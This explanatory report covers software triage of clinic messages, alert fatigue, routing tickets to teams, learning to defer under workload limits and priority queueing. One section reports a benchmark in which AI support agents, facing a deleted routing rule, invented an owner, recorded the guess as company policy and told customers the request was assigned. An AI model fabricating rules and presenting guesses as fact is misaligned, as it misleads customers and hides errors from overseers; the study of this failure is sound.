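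They also set two targets in advance. Software that sorts messages without a physician had to reach 80% on both recall and specificity. They based this on a trial of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own, which achieved 87.2% recall and 90.7% specificity. Software that sends every flagged message to a clinician had to reach at least 80% recall, with no minimum specificity.

No configuration met the target for triage without a physician. The table shows eight of the 13.

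| Tool | Flagged (of 2,000) | Hazards caught (of 165) | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,825 | 160 | 0.970 | 0.093 |
| Controller, reward-maximising version | 1,828 | 154 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| Controller, version with a tuned cut-off | 10 | 4 | 0.024 | 0.997 |
| XGBoost (a combination of decision trees) | 577 | 70 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.5 | 305 | 53 | 0.321 | 0.863 |
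| Claude Opus 4.7 | 286 | 49 | 0.297 | 0.871 |
| Keyword rules | 42 | 10 | 0.061 | 0.983 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.995 |

The two versions of the controller rank messages identically, but one flagged 1,828 messages and the other flagged 10. The researchers had tuned the cut-off of the version that flagged 10 for high recall, but it caught only 2.4% of hazards. Its probabilities were not comparable between the messages used to set the cut-off and the test messages. An organisation that copies a cut-off from one set of patients to another risks the same result.

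No cut-off could have made these tools accurate, because they ranked the messages badly. The best tool, XGBoost, scored a hazardous message higher than an ordinary one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its most balanced cut-off, it flagged about 59% of hazardous messages (recall) and left about 59% of ordinary ones unflagged (specificity). The team also tried 217 ways of combining the tools' results and 156 two-stage arrangements in which both tools had to agree. The best balanced combination reached 68.5% recall and 57.5% specificity.

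The language models did far better on 41 scenarios that physicians had written for comparison. With the labelled examples, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught all 27 hazards in the scenarios, but only 36 and 43 of the 165 hazards in the real messages. Nearly 60% of the real messages contained colloquial language, compared with about 20% of the scenarios. The study suggests that the labelled examples helped only when a message followed a typical pattern, which would fit the earlier findings on spelling and dialect.

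Some features of the test probably put the software at a disadvantage. The tools received each message without the surrounding conversation. The language models gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so the researchers could not lower their cut-offs. The researchers also tried only one instruction, which told the models to err towards escalation. The patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as Medicaid adults nationally, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Several of the authors work at Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients, and the tools tested included a decision-support system already in use. That system did no better than the rest, so the affiliation does not seem to have biased the results in its favour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better on the same messages.

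### What triage saves per 1,000 messages

Two arrangements met the target for software with a clinician behind it. One was logistic regression with a lower cut-off than most organisations would tolerate, and the other sent a message to a clinician if at least two of the 13 tools flagged it. The table compares them with a strict arrangement that flags a message only when both the controller and Claude do. The strict arrangement's figures are calculated from its recall of 0.297 and specificity of 0.874. Some counts are fractions because a thousand messages contain 82.5 hazards on average.

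| Arrangement | Flagged | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Hazards caught by picking as many messages at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more tools flag it | 878 | 77.5 | 5 | 72 |
| Logistic regression, low cut-off | 729 | 70.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Controller and Claude both flag it | 140 | 24.5 | 58 | 12 |
| Target for triage without a physician (never reached) | 250 | 66 | 16.5 | 21 |

The strict arrangement lets staff skip 860 of every thousand messages but misses 70% of the hazards. The low cut-off misses few hazards but lets staff skip only 271 messages, and the rule of two or more tools lets them skip 122. These last two do only a little better than skipping messages at random. The low cut-off misses 12 hazards, while skipping 271 messages at random would miss about 22.

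Whether that is worth having depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the controller's training, the penalty for a missed hazard was 25 times the penalty for a false alarm. With that weighting, a message is worth flagging when 25 times its chance of being a hazard exceeds its chance of being ordinary, which means a chance above 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Hazards make up more than 3.8% of the unflagged messages under both arrangements, at 4.4% with the low cut-off and 4.1% with the rule of two or more tools. So a clinic that accepts the 25-to-1 weighting should have its clinicians read everything. At 20 to 1, both arrangements are slightly better than reading everything. The weighting was a training setting, not a measurement of harm, and the calculation assumes that clinicians recognise every hazard they read.

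The study counted messages and did not measure clinicians' time, so it can't show how much time any arrangement would save in practice. Triage might save more in a real inbox, because the researchers had already removed the administrative messages, which may be easier for software to set aside. Staff could also read the 140 flagged messages first and then all the others, and the cut-off would then affect only who waits.

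*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers breast-screening software that rules out low-risk scans so that no radiologist reads them. It assumes that radiologists would then find some of the cancers they now miss among the remaining scans, and sets the cut-off so that these extra detections equal the number of cancers in the unread scans. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they now miss, they could skip about 36% of scans, and if they found 70%, about 53%. The share they could skip therefore depends largely on a guess about how many more cancers they would find. The total number of missed cancers stays the same, but some women's cancers would be found while other women's cancers would go unread.

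### When staffing sets the cut-off

When setting the cut-off, many organisations start from the number of requests their staff can read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items needing review, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time. For example, ten hours of staff time a day, at six minutes a message, allows 100 messages. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on measuring classifiers, similarly requires that true and false alarms together not exceed the number staff can handle, as in a hospital where nurses have limited time to respond.

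If staff can read K requests a day and take the highest-scoring ones, the K-th highest score becomes the cut-off. It then moves with the day's volume. Suppose that out of every 1,000 messages, 50 score above 0.8, and 10 of these are urgent. Another 50 score between 0.6 and 0.8 (5 urgent), 100 between 0.4 and 0.6 (3 urgent), and the other 800 lower still (2 urgent). With K at 100, three days might look like this:

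| | Messages | Urgent | Effective cut-off | Urgent messages read | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 500 | 10 | 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Normal day | 1,000 | 20 | 0.6 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 15% |
| Busy day | 2,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

The model is the same on all three days, but when messages double from a normal day to a busy one, missed cases quadruple. Precision improves because staff see only the top of the ranking, so a manager who tracks precision would think the busy day went well. A supplier's recall figure from a test at a fixed cut-off applies only on days when staff can keep up.

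Banks have sometimes capped alerts about suspicious payments to suit the size of their teams. A cap does more damage if it keeps the earliest alerts instead of the highest-scoring ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded attacks on computer systems with a rolling limit of ten alerts. In one recording, four of five detectors agreed on the two alerts that pointed to a real attack, but the limit discarded both because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered them. In another recording, a limit of ten kept both attacks and a limit of five lost both. The paper presents these cases as counterexamples, not as an estimate of how often such limits fail.

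An organisation can also keep a fixed cut-off and let the queue grow. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared ways of handling overload by speeding up a stream of security events until its detector could not keep pace. With the stream running at 100,000 times its real speed, queuing everything preserved the detector's recall of 0.70, but delays reached 85 hours. Dropping events as they arrived lost 72% of them and reduced recall to 0.43. Discarding mainly low-value sources kept recall at 0.69 but still left delays of 62 hours. A team of nurses with too many messages has the same choices, and can also hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

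Setting the cut-off by a share of recent volume is not always the best use of scarce staff. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments and the analysts who investigate it. It compares a share rule, which flagged the top-scoring share of recent payments and shrank that share as the queue grew, with a probability rule, which relied on the estimated probability of fraud. With half the usual analysts, the simulated loss share was 0.399 under the share rule and 0.314 under the probability rule. With normal staffing, the gap was only 0.012. The share rule flagged some of each hour's payments whatever their probability of fraud, and more of its alerts expired before an analyst reached them. It did better only when the scores were so distorted that the probabilities meant little, because distorted scores can still rank payments in the right order.

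*From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on intensive care, proposes that staff and developers agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, making 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert, nurses get six alerts a day, and at 20% precision about five of those need no action. If the unit will accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, the model needs an alert rate below 1.7% and a precision of at least 33%. Neither limit restricts how many patients the model misses, so it could meet both and still miss most of those who deteriorate.

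*P-WIN deployment* describes a system that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The developers chose the cut-off that had caught 80% of past deteriorations, and limited the number of alerts with a 12-hour pause after each one. A child who worsens again during the pause sets off no new alert.

### How staff respond to false alarms

Managers who choose cut-offs tend to fear misses more than false alarms. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital managers said their biggest worry was an alert that failed to appear, and that too few alerts were riskier than too many. Clinicians in the same interviews said that false alarms had made them lose trust in the alerts, and that they dismissed most of them whether or not they were right.

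*AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) discusses 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente. Staff rated the urgency of 3.3% of patients, or 176,131 people, too low. On arrival, they gave the most urgent rating to only about two-thirds of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention. Rating urgency too high was far more common, and it leads to unnecessary tests, larger bills and longer waits for everyone else.

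Too many flags can also cause misses, if staff stop responding properly. Researchers call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue, and they measure it poorly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 systematic reviews, only one of which had a working definition of alert fatigue, based on the number of alerts. Most of the reviews reported how many alerts appeared and how often doctors accepted or dismissed them, but only three reported whether the dismissals were appropriate.

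Dismissing a false alarm is the correct response, so a high dismissal rate does not show that staff have stopped reading alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that one hospital system recorded 3.7 million interrupting alerts in six months. Of 1,500 alert types, 11 produced nearly half of all dismissals. Staff dismissed about 95% of the alerts of those 11 types, compared with 75% for the others. The 95% rate could mean that staff had stopped reading these alerts, or that they read them carefully and 95% were wrong.

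Dismissals of repeated alerts can also be interpreted in two ways. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that a patient's genes might make common painkillers riskier. Each additional alert made a dismissal more likely. The researchers note that alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, so a clinician may have known that the patient was already taking the drug without trouble.

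Staff report worse responses to alarms than observers have seen. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that fatigue led to silenced or ignored alarms. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026) surveyed 92 nurses and nursing technicians at a hospital in São Paulo, and 69 said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. The researchers also watched devices in the same units for 84 hours and timed 49 alarms. Staff responded after 2.5 minutes on average, but three responses took more than five minutes, two of them about 14. The sample is small, the hospital is accredited and had already silenced its breathing-rate alarms, and staff could probably tell that someone was watching. On a ward with many more alarms, observed responses might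 be closer to what staff report.

Cutting the number of alerts is a more direct test of alert fatigue. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread, though 76% also found them helpful. The hospital then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, so the removed alerts evidently had little effect on it. A theory of fatigue also predicts that doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts, but the result does not show this.

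People who are tired of false alarms sometimes make changes that remain after they are gone. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerting, and 30 found mainly negative effects. In some of the studies, staff had switched alarms off or avoided them. Security teams write exceptions into their detection rules to stop known false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions accumulate in collections of rules and persist. Each exception lowers recall for real attacks that look like the false alarm.

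Lowering the cut-off can mean that staff handle fewer urgent cases properly, even though the system flags more of them. Suppose recall rises from 80% to 90%, but the extra false alarms cut the share of flagged urgent cases that staff handle properly from 90% to 75%. Staff then properly handle 67.5% of all urgent cases, down from 72%. These numbers are invented, and few organisations could supply real ones. They would need to measure, as Ray and colleagues recommend, any sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. An organisation could record that baseline before lowering its cut-off.

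## How a request is matched to a person, and how it goes to the wrong one

After software has labelled or flagged a request, the organisation still has to choose who will deal with it. Software can make that choice by looking up the label in a table, copying past assignments, or reading the organisation's documents to work out who is responsible. Much of the research comes from software companies and open-source projects, whose ticket systems usually record every person or team a report passes through.

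### A table of teams and rules

Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, built a test around a fictional company, Redwood Inference, that runs AI models for business customers. Those customers sometimes ask for an export of their audit log, the record of who did what in their account. The team that handles the request depends on how Redwood hosts the customer's service:

| Customer's deployment | Team |
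|---|---|
| Hosted | Eng Platform |
| Dedicated | Eng Infra |
| Private | Private Deployments |

To use this table, software has to recognise from the message that the customer wants an audit-log export and find the deployment type in the account record. It then looks up the matching row and writes the team's name on the ticket.

Anyone can read such a table and correct it by editing a row. If a row is missing, the lookup returns nothing, and a sensibly written program leaves the ticket in an unassigned queue for a person to sort out. But even with a correct table, a ticket goes to the wrong team if the software has already misread it, for example by taking the export request for a billing question. Tables also go out of date. During the test, Redwood moves responsibility for leaked API keys (the passwords that programs use) to its security team, and those tickets would keep going to the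 old owner until someone updated the table.

### Copying past assignments

A large project has too many possible owners for anyone to maintain a table of who knows what. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 234 papers on triage in software engineering and describe two decades of attempts to learn it from old bug reports instead.

The usual method is to train a classifier on resolved bug reports to predict from a report's text which developer will fix it. The classifier scores every developer for each new report, and the software either assigns the report to the top scorer or shows a person the first few names. Anvik and colleagues did this in 2006 with standard text classifiers. Other systems instead search for the most similar old reports and rank the developers who fixed them, often giving recent fixes more weight.

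Records of past bug reports are a flawed guide to who should get the next one. In some projects the person who writes a fix has no permission to add it to the program, so a colleague adds it and gets the credit. A small group of developers fixes most bugs, so the classifier tends to choose them, which can overload them and leave rarer kinds of report with the wrong person. New recruits have no record. When a company reorganises its teams or someone leaves, the classifier keeps following outdated assignments until somebody retrains it.

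Companies have responded by simplifying the task. Many route reports to teams, not individuals, partly because teams outlast their members. In a study of Ericsson's reports, covered by Zhao and colleagues, the software assigned a report only when its confidence score was high enough. As with the cut-off in the previous section, a higher threshold means fewer wrong assignments but leaves more reports for people to sort. The same study found that adding alarm logs and crash data to the text did not improve accuracy. Another team found that simple fields, such as who reported the bug and which component it concerned, predicted the developer better than sophisticated analysis of the text did. This is a disadvantage for organisations whose requests arrive as free text without such fields.

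Triage software can also learn from past mistakes. Jeong and colleagues (2009) recorded the chain of developers that each report passed through and built a "tossing graph", which gives the probability that a report sent to one developer will move on to another. If 70 of 100 reports wrongly sent to a network team ended up with the database team, 50 of them after going to the security team, the software can learn to send the next one straight from the network team to the database team, or to try the database team first.

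### Reading the documents

A language model can route requests by reading an organisation's documents, without records of past assignments. In the test by Devanathan and colleagues, an AI coding agent first reads the company's documents, staff chats and ticketing instructions, and uses them to build a support agent with its own notes and tools. When a customer writes, the support agent looks up the account, asks questions, finds the rule that applies and fills in the ticket, including the responsible team. It can handle new kinds of request and new teams, as long as the documents mention them.

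Old documents can mislead this method, just as old assignments can mislead a classifier. The researchers' largest test used a fictional airline with more than 10,000 documents, whose rules changed in stages. Support agents that searched the original documents had a pass rate 11 to 13 percentage points lower on tickets where a rule had changed than on tickets where it was new, because they could still find the old version. The drop was 3 to 7 points for agents whose builder had rewritten the documents into current notes. These pass rates cover the whole ticket, including refunds and priorities, so they do not isolate errors in choosing a team.

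Agents handled 66% of tickets correctly when the customer was cooperative, but less than half that share when the customer got a detail wrong and corrected it in the next message, because many agents had already acted on the wrong detail. When customers repeatedly demanded to speak to a person, some agents handed over tickets that the rules told them to keep. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so differences between the tickets may explain some of the gap.

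Triangle, a system also covered in the review by Zhao and colleagues, tries to catch wrong choices by requiring agreement among the candidate teams. One component reduces the incident to key phrases, and another picks five possible teams by combining word matching with a language model. Software representing those teams then checks monitoring logs and votes. If more than half of the candidates agree on a team, that team gets the incident. Otherwise the system chooses again with the extra information, for up to five rounds. This approach makes sense when a team's own monitoring can show whether the fault is there. It would help less with a letter to a benefits office, where no team has such evidence.

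### When software can answer or pass the case on

All these methods assume that a person will handle the request. Some systems can also answer it themselves, so they have to decide whether to answer and, if not, whom to ask. Researchers call training software to make this choice "learning to defer."

An older approach passes on every case about which the software is unsure. That ignores whether anyone else would do better. If the software has a 55% chance of being right about a garbled message and the available staff have a 50% chance, passing it on makes things worse. Learning to defer compares all the options. For a request *x*, it estimates how likely the software and each person are to be right, and picks the highest:

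$$\text{choice}(x) = \arg\max_{a}\; P(a \text{ is right} \mid x)$$

Here *a* can be the software or any member of staff. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that this rule treats all errors alike, and that in medicine, for instance, a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm. With unequal costs, the rule becomes to choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

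$$\text{cost}(a \mid x) = c_{\text{false}}\,P(a \text{ raises a false alarm} \mid x) + c_{\text{miss}}\,P(a \text{ misses a real case} \mid x)$$

Suppose a message has a 10% chance of being urgent and could go to either of two nurses. The more cautious nurse misses 5% of urgent messages and calls 30% of ordinary ones urgent. Her colleague misses 20% of urgent messages and calls 5% of ordinary ones urgent. The cautious nurse has a 27.5% chance of being wrong about this message (0.5% for a miss and 27% for a false alarm), while her colleague has a 6.5% chance (2% and 4.5%). If all errors are equally bad, the colleague should get the message. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cautious nurse should get it, because the expected harm is 0.37 with her and 0.445 with her colleague, counting a false alarm as 1.

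To apply either rule, the software needs an estimate of how good each person is at each kind of case. Earlier methods generally needed every member of staff to judge every training case, which is impractical for a busy organisation. The method of Alves and colleagues needs only one person's judgement per case. It trains a single model on each case and the identity of the person who handled it, to predict whether that person will be right.

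That makes the method far more practical, but it still has two requirements. The organisation has to know the correct answer for each past case, but many triage teams never find out what happened to the requests they set aside. The past cases should also have gone to staff more or less at random, as they did in the experiment. In most workplaces the hardest cases go to the most experienced people, who may then have the worst records. The model can allow for this only if its input features capture what made those cases hard.

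### When the best person is full

If one person is better than everyone else at everything, both rules send that person every case. Alves and colleagues therefore add a limit on how many cases each person can take in a given period, such as a day, and choose all the assignments in that period together:

$$\max_{A}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{a} P(a \text{ is right} \mid x_i)\,A_{i,a} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{a} A_{i,a} = 1, \quad \sum_{i} A_{i,j} \le H_j$$

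*A* is a grid of ones and zeros in which a one means that case *i* goes to option *a*. The first condition assigns each case to exactly one option, and the second limits person *j* to at most *H<sub>j</sub>* cases.

Suppose three messages arrive, and Ana has time for one and Ben for two. The table gives each person's chance of handling each message correctly.

| Message | Ana | Ben | Ana's advantage |
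|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

Ana is the better match for all three messages, but giving her all of them would exceed her limit. If she takes message 1, the first to arrive, the expected number of correct outcomes is 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.30. If she takes message 3, it is 2.35, and if she takes message 2, it is 2.55. She should get message 2, because replacing her with Ben there would lower the chance of a correct outcome the most. She is most likely to handle message 1 correctly, but Ben would handle it nearly as well.

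Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that with two people the best policy always has this form: the person with limited time gets the cases where their advantage is largest. For any number of people, they show that an organisation can achieve the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's score and then picking the highest:

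$$\text{choice}(x) = \arg\max_{a}\,\{\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a\}$$

In this formula, *μ<sub>a</sub>(x)* is person *a*'s expected accuracy on the case and *λ<sub>a</sub>* is a shadow price for that person's time. If *λ<sub>a</sub>* is 20 points for Ana and 0 for Ben, Ana's scores fall to 75, 70 and 65, while Ben's stay at 90, 60 and 75. Ana gets message 2 and Ben gets the others, as before. Once the shadow prices are set, the software can assign each message as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the day's messages.

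The right price is not known in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust it as they go. Each time a person gets a case, their price rises, and each time they don't, it falls a little, never going below zero. The size of the steps depends on the share of cases that person is supposed to take. This method keeps to the limits only in the long run. If Ana's target is one case in three and her price rises 20 points with each case she gets, she would get messages 1 and 2 before her price became high enough to send message 3 to Ben. That hardly matters over a thousand messages, but on this afternoon Ana has twice as much work as she has time for. Alves and colleagues avoid the problem by enforcing limits within each batch, but they have to collect a batch before assigning anything.

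The gain from matching requests to people depends on how much their strengths differ across types of case. Wu and colleagues give an example with two language models answering multiple-choice questions. LLaMa-13B got 47% right overall and Cohere Small 32%, but Cohere Small did better on college chemistry. A policy that assigns questions by subject can use the model that is weaker overall on the subjects where it does better. If the gap in ability between two people were the same on every type of case, dividing the cases between them at random would work as well as matching.

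Wu and colleagues report consistent gains over random assignment in experiments with human annotators, classifiers and language models. Alves and colleagues, all but one of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, report that their method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in simulated bank fraud cases. The nine fraud analysts were also simulated, using a formula that set how often they erred based on the features of each application. A model can learn a formula more easily than the habits of a person who gets tired or changes their mind, so the saving with real analysts could be smaller. Wu and colleagues assume that the software quickly learns whether each answer was right, which is true for quiz questions but rarely for messages to a clinic.

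Researchers have proposed ways to assign software bugs that take developers' time into account. Zhao and colleagues describe one method that combines each bug's priority with developers' experience and available time, and another that estimates how long each fix will take and accounts for bugs that must wait until others are fixed. A third can postpone an assignment if a better-suited developer will soon be free. Most of the simpler formulas count cases but leave out how long a request will wait in the chosen person's queue. That wait can matter more than a few points of accuracy.

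### What a wrong assignment costs

A ticket makes no progress while the wrong team reads it and passes it on. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a major problem in both bug fixing and cloud services, where an incident may be affecting customers the whole time, but they don't quantify it. They say that reassignment significantly increases resolution time, and that developers of routing software should judge it by how many times a report is passed on and how long it takes to resolve, as well as by accuracy.

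Small gains in accuracy could prevent many wrong deliveries. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of reaching the right team, a ticket visits an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong teams. For 1,000 tickets, that means about 429 wrong deliveries when 70% of attempts are right and 250 when 80% are, a reduction of about four in ten. The assumption of equal probability is crude, because a team that receives the wrong ticket often knows where it should have gone, which reduces further misrouting, while a confusing ticket may be misrouted several times.

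Accuracy figures for automated routing are easy to misread. Many studies give "top-k" accuracy, the share of bug reports for which the right developer is among the software's first *k* suggestions, with *k* as high as 20. Top-5 accuracy is useful when a person picks from a short list, but software that assigns the ticket itself uses only its first suggestion, so top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure.

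A better measure compares the routes requests take with and without the software. Zhao and colleagues describe one from a 2020 paper on a system called Scouts. It calculates the time saved by sending incidents directly to the right team ("gain-in") and by keeping them away from the wrong ones ("gain-out"). An organisation should also subtract the time lost on tickets that the software misroutes but a person would have sent correctly. If people get 700 of 1,000 tickets right and the software gets 800, the software may have corrected 150 human mistakes and added 50 new ones.

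The data needed to determine how much deployed systems save is mostly private. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google hold the records of cloud incidents, and nearly all the published papers describe that data only in outline, so other researchers can't check the results or compare systems. Hundreds of thousands of bug reports from Mozilla and Eclipse are public, but a good score on them shows only that the software can reproduce old assignments, not that developers fixed anything sooner.

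An organisation can count reassignments in its own ticket log, but some of them are sensible, because the first team found the cause only by investigating, or fixed its part and passed on the rest. The count also leaves out tickets that the wrong team closed, or handled badly without realising that they belonged elsewhere. Researchers have built tools, such as DeepCT, that update the choice of team as engineers add comments, on the assumption that the first choice will often be provisional.

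### A missing rule and a confident guess

Devanathan and colleagues tested what AI support agents do when the documents don't say who is responsible. They kept 67 Redwood tickets the same and gave seven builders five versions of the company's documents. In the "incomplete" version, they deleted the rule that matches audit-log exports to teams, and the export instructions listed the question as open: "Routing owners by deployment mode: pending platform ownership update." The correct response was to leave the team field alone or hand the ticket to a person.

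Ten tickets depended on the missing rule, and only 8 of the 70 attempts at them across the seven builders passed. In 57 attempts, the support agent sent the ticket to Eng Platform, the team that handled hosted customers under the deleted rule. In 17 of those 57, the agent also told the customer that the platform team had the request. Agents set a wrong team in 61 attempts in all, 55 of them in response to the customer's first message.

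All seven builders had guessed who owns audit-log exports and written the guess in the notes, although the documents no longer named an owner. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, found "Platform On-Call, Audit/Events" on a page about whom to wake in an emergency, and matched it to the nearest name in the ticketing system's list of teams. When a customer later wrote in, the guess looked to the support agent like an ordinary company rule.

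Six of the eight passes came from an agent built by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and two from one built by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents from the other five builders failed all ten tickets. (According to the paper's main text, agents from six builders failed every ticket, but its detailed count shows passes for two of the seven.) The successful agents hadn't detected the gap either. They passed because they waited to collect all the details before choosing a team, and the conversation ended before they chose. Carbon's notes still assigned exports for hosted customers to Eng Platform.

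The rate of 57 in 70 may not carry over to other systems, because the tickets and customers were simulated, each builder had one try, and one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran every support agent. But the result does not appear to be due to one builder, since all seven wrote the guess into their notes.

A wrong guess of this kind is harder to notice than a failed lookup. If a table has no row for a request, the ticket sits in a visible pile or triggers a warning. A language model that guesses assigns the ticket to a real team, and the log records a successful assignment. The customer may get a reassuring reply. The receiving team may find the request plausible and do the work, so nobody learns that the rule is missing. If the team sends the ticket back, the error looks like an ordinary mistake. The guess may also be right for some customers, as Eng Platform would have been for hosted ones under the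 old rule.

A confidence threshold might not help, because an agent that finds an owner in its notes has good reason to be confident even if the notes are wrong. A stronger check would require the software to quote the rule behind each assignment and have ordinary code confirm that the quotation exists. Devanathan and colleagues used this check on the language model that inspected the agents' files. If the model credited an agent with knowing a rule but could not quote it exactly, the code rejected the claim. For routing, the code would have to search the company's original documents, because if it had searched the agent's own notes, it would have found the invented line and accepted it.

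The benchmark's automatic scoring can also hide where such a mistake began. It attributed all 61 wrong assignments to the support agent and none to the builder, because it counts a builder at fault only for omitting a rule that exists, not for inventing one. An organisation that traced its own errors this way would try to fix the agent's behaviour and leave the invented rule in place.

### A tip that went nowhere

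People also fail to pass requests to the right place, even when a clear rule covers the case. On 14 February 2018, a former student shot and killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. In *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI's then deputy director gave the US Senate the bureau's account of two earlier tips about the shooter.

The FBI takes tips from the public through a national call centre in West Virginia, where more than 160 staff handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 e-mail tips in 2017, or roughly 4,100 a day. In September of that year, a man in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment by a user named "Nikolas Cruz", who wrote about becoming a professional school shooter. The call centre sent the tip to the FBI's office in Jackson, Mississippi, and an agent and a local officer interviewed the man. The agent searched for the commenter, decided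 that nobody could identify him, and closed the lead on 11 October.

On 5 January 2018 a close friend of the Cruz family rang the same call centre. The caller said that Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, wanted to kill people and might shoot up a school. The operator searched the FBI's databases, found the closed lead from Mississippi and consulted a supervisor. The FBI then closed the matter without sending it to any field office. Reuters, in *FBI says it did not properly follow-up tip on accused Florida shooter*, quoted the bureau's admission that its procedures required staff to treat the call as a potential threat to life and forward it to the Miami office.

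Bowdich did not explain why the operator and supervisor closed the tip. The earlier lead may have made it look like something the FBI had already dealt with. If so, they drew the wrong conclusion, because the agent had closed that lead for lack of a name, and this caller knew who Cruz was. Bowdich accepted that the FBI should have done more but said that nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

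This case shows that a misrouted request can go unnoticed when people do the routing, just as it can with software. No other office received the tip, so none could send it back, and FBI staff found the two records only when they searched their files after the shooting. Afterwards the bureau doubled the number of special agent supervisors who review tips taken by other staff. The operator who took the January call had already consulted a supervisor, though Bowdich does not say whether that supervisor was a special agent. This is one disastrous case among about 1.5 million contacts a year, so it can't show how often the call centre makes such mistakes, or whether software would make fewer.

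## How priority changes waiting times

A request that reaches the right person may still have to wait behind others. If software moves it forward, every request it overtakes waits longer. How much longer depends mainly on how busy the staff are and how many requests the software flags.

### A queue with one nurse

Suppose one nurse answers messages that arrive at random. Each message takes *m* minutes on average, and the nurse finishes one before starting another. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short, a few are long, and the expected time left on a message is always *m*, however long the nurse has spent on it. The load *r* is the share of the nurse's time that messages take up. It has to be below 1, or the queue grows without end.

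If the nurse works in arrival order, the average wait before the nurse opens a message is

$$W = \frac{r\,m}{1 - r}$$

Now suppose that software flags some messages and the nurse always takes those first. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the load from flagged messages alone. A new flagged message has to wait for the message in progress, if there is one. The nurse is busy with probability *r* and then needs another *m* minutes on average, which adds *rm*. It also has to wait for the flagged messages already in the queue. Their average number is their arrival rate times their average wait *W*<sub>1</sub>, and each takes *m* minutes, which adds *r*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>. So *W*<sub>1</sub> = *rm* + *r*<sub>1</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>, and therefore

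$$W_1 = \frac{r\,m}{1 - r_1}$$

An unflagged message waits for the message in progress, for everything already in the queue, and for any flagged messages that arrive while it waits. Adding these up in the same way gives

$$W_2 = \frac{r\,m}{(1 - r_1)(1 - r)}$$

The table gives the average waits in minutes when each message takes 10 minutes and the software flags 20% of them.

| Load | No triage | Flagged | Unflagged |
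|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 11 | 110 |
| 0.98 | 490 | 12 | 609 |

At a load of 0.9, a flagged message gains 79 minutes and each unflagged one loses 20. The average over all messages is still 90 minutes, because the nurse works no faster than before. (This holds only if flagged messages take as long to handle as the others. If they take longer, putting them first raises the average.)

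At a load of 0.98 the nurse handles only about 9% more messages than at 0.9, but the wait without triage is more than five times as long. With triage, the wait for flagged messages rises only from 11 minutes to 12, while unflagged messages wait about ten hours. A manager who tracks only the flagged queue would not see that longer wait.

### Which urgent requests gain

If the software flags a share *f* of all requests and its recall is *R*, the average wait of urgent requests falls by

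$$(R - f)\,(W_2 - W_1)$$

Urgent requests therefore have a shorter average wait only when the software flags a larger share of them than of requests in general. Software that flagged requests at random would have a recall *R* equal to the flagged share *f*, and the average wait for urgent requests would not change. With 80% recall and 20% of requests flagged, at a load of 0.9, urgent requests wait 31 minutes on average instead of 90.

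Within that average, four out of five urgent messages wait 11 minutes. The software misses the rest, which wait 110 minutes, 20 minutes longer than they would without it. At a load of 0.98, missed messages wait two hours longer than they would without the software.

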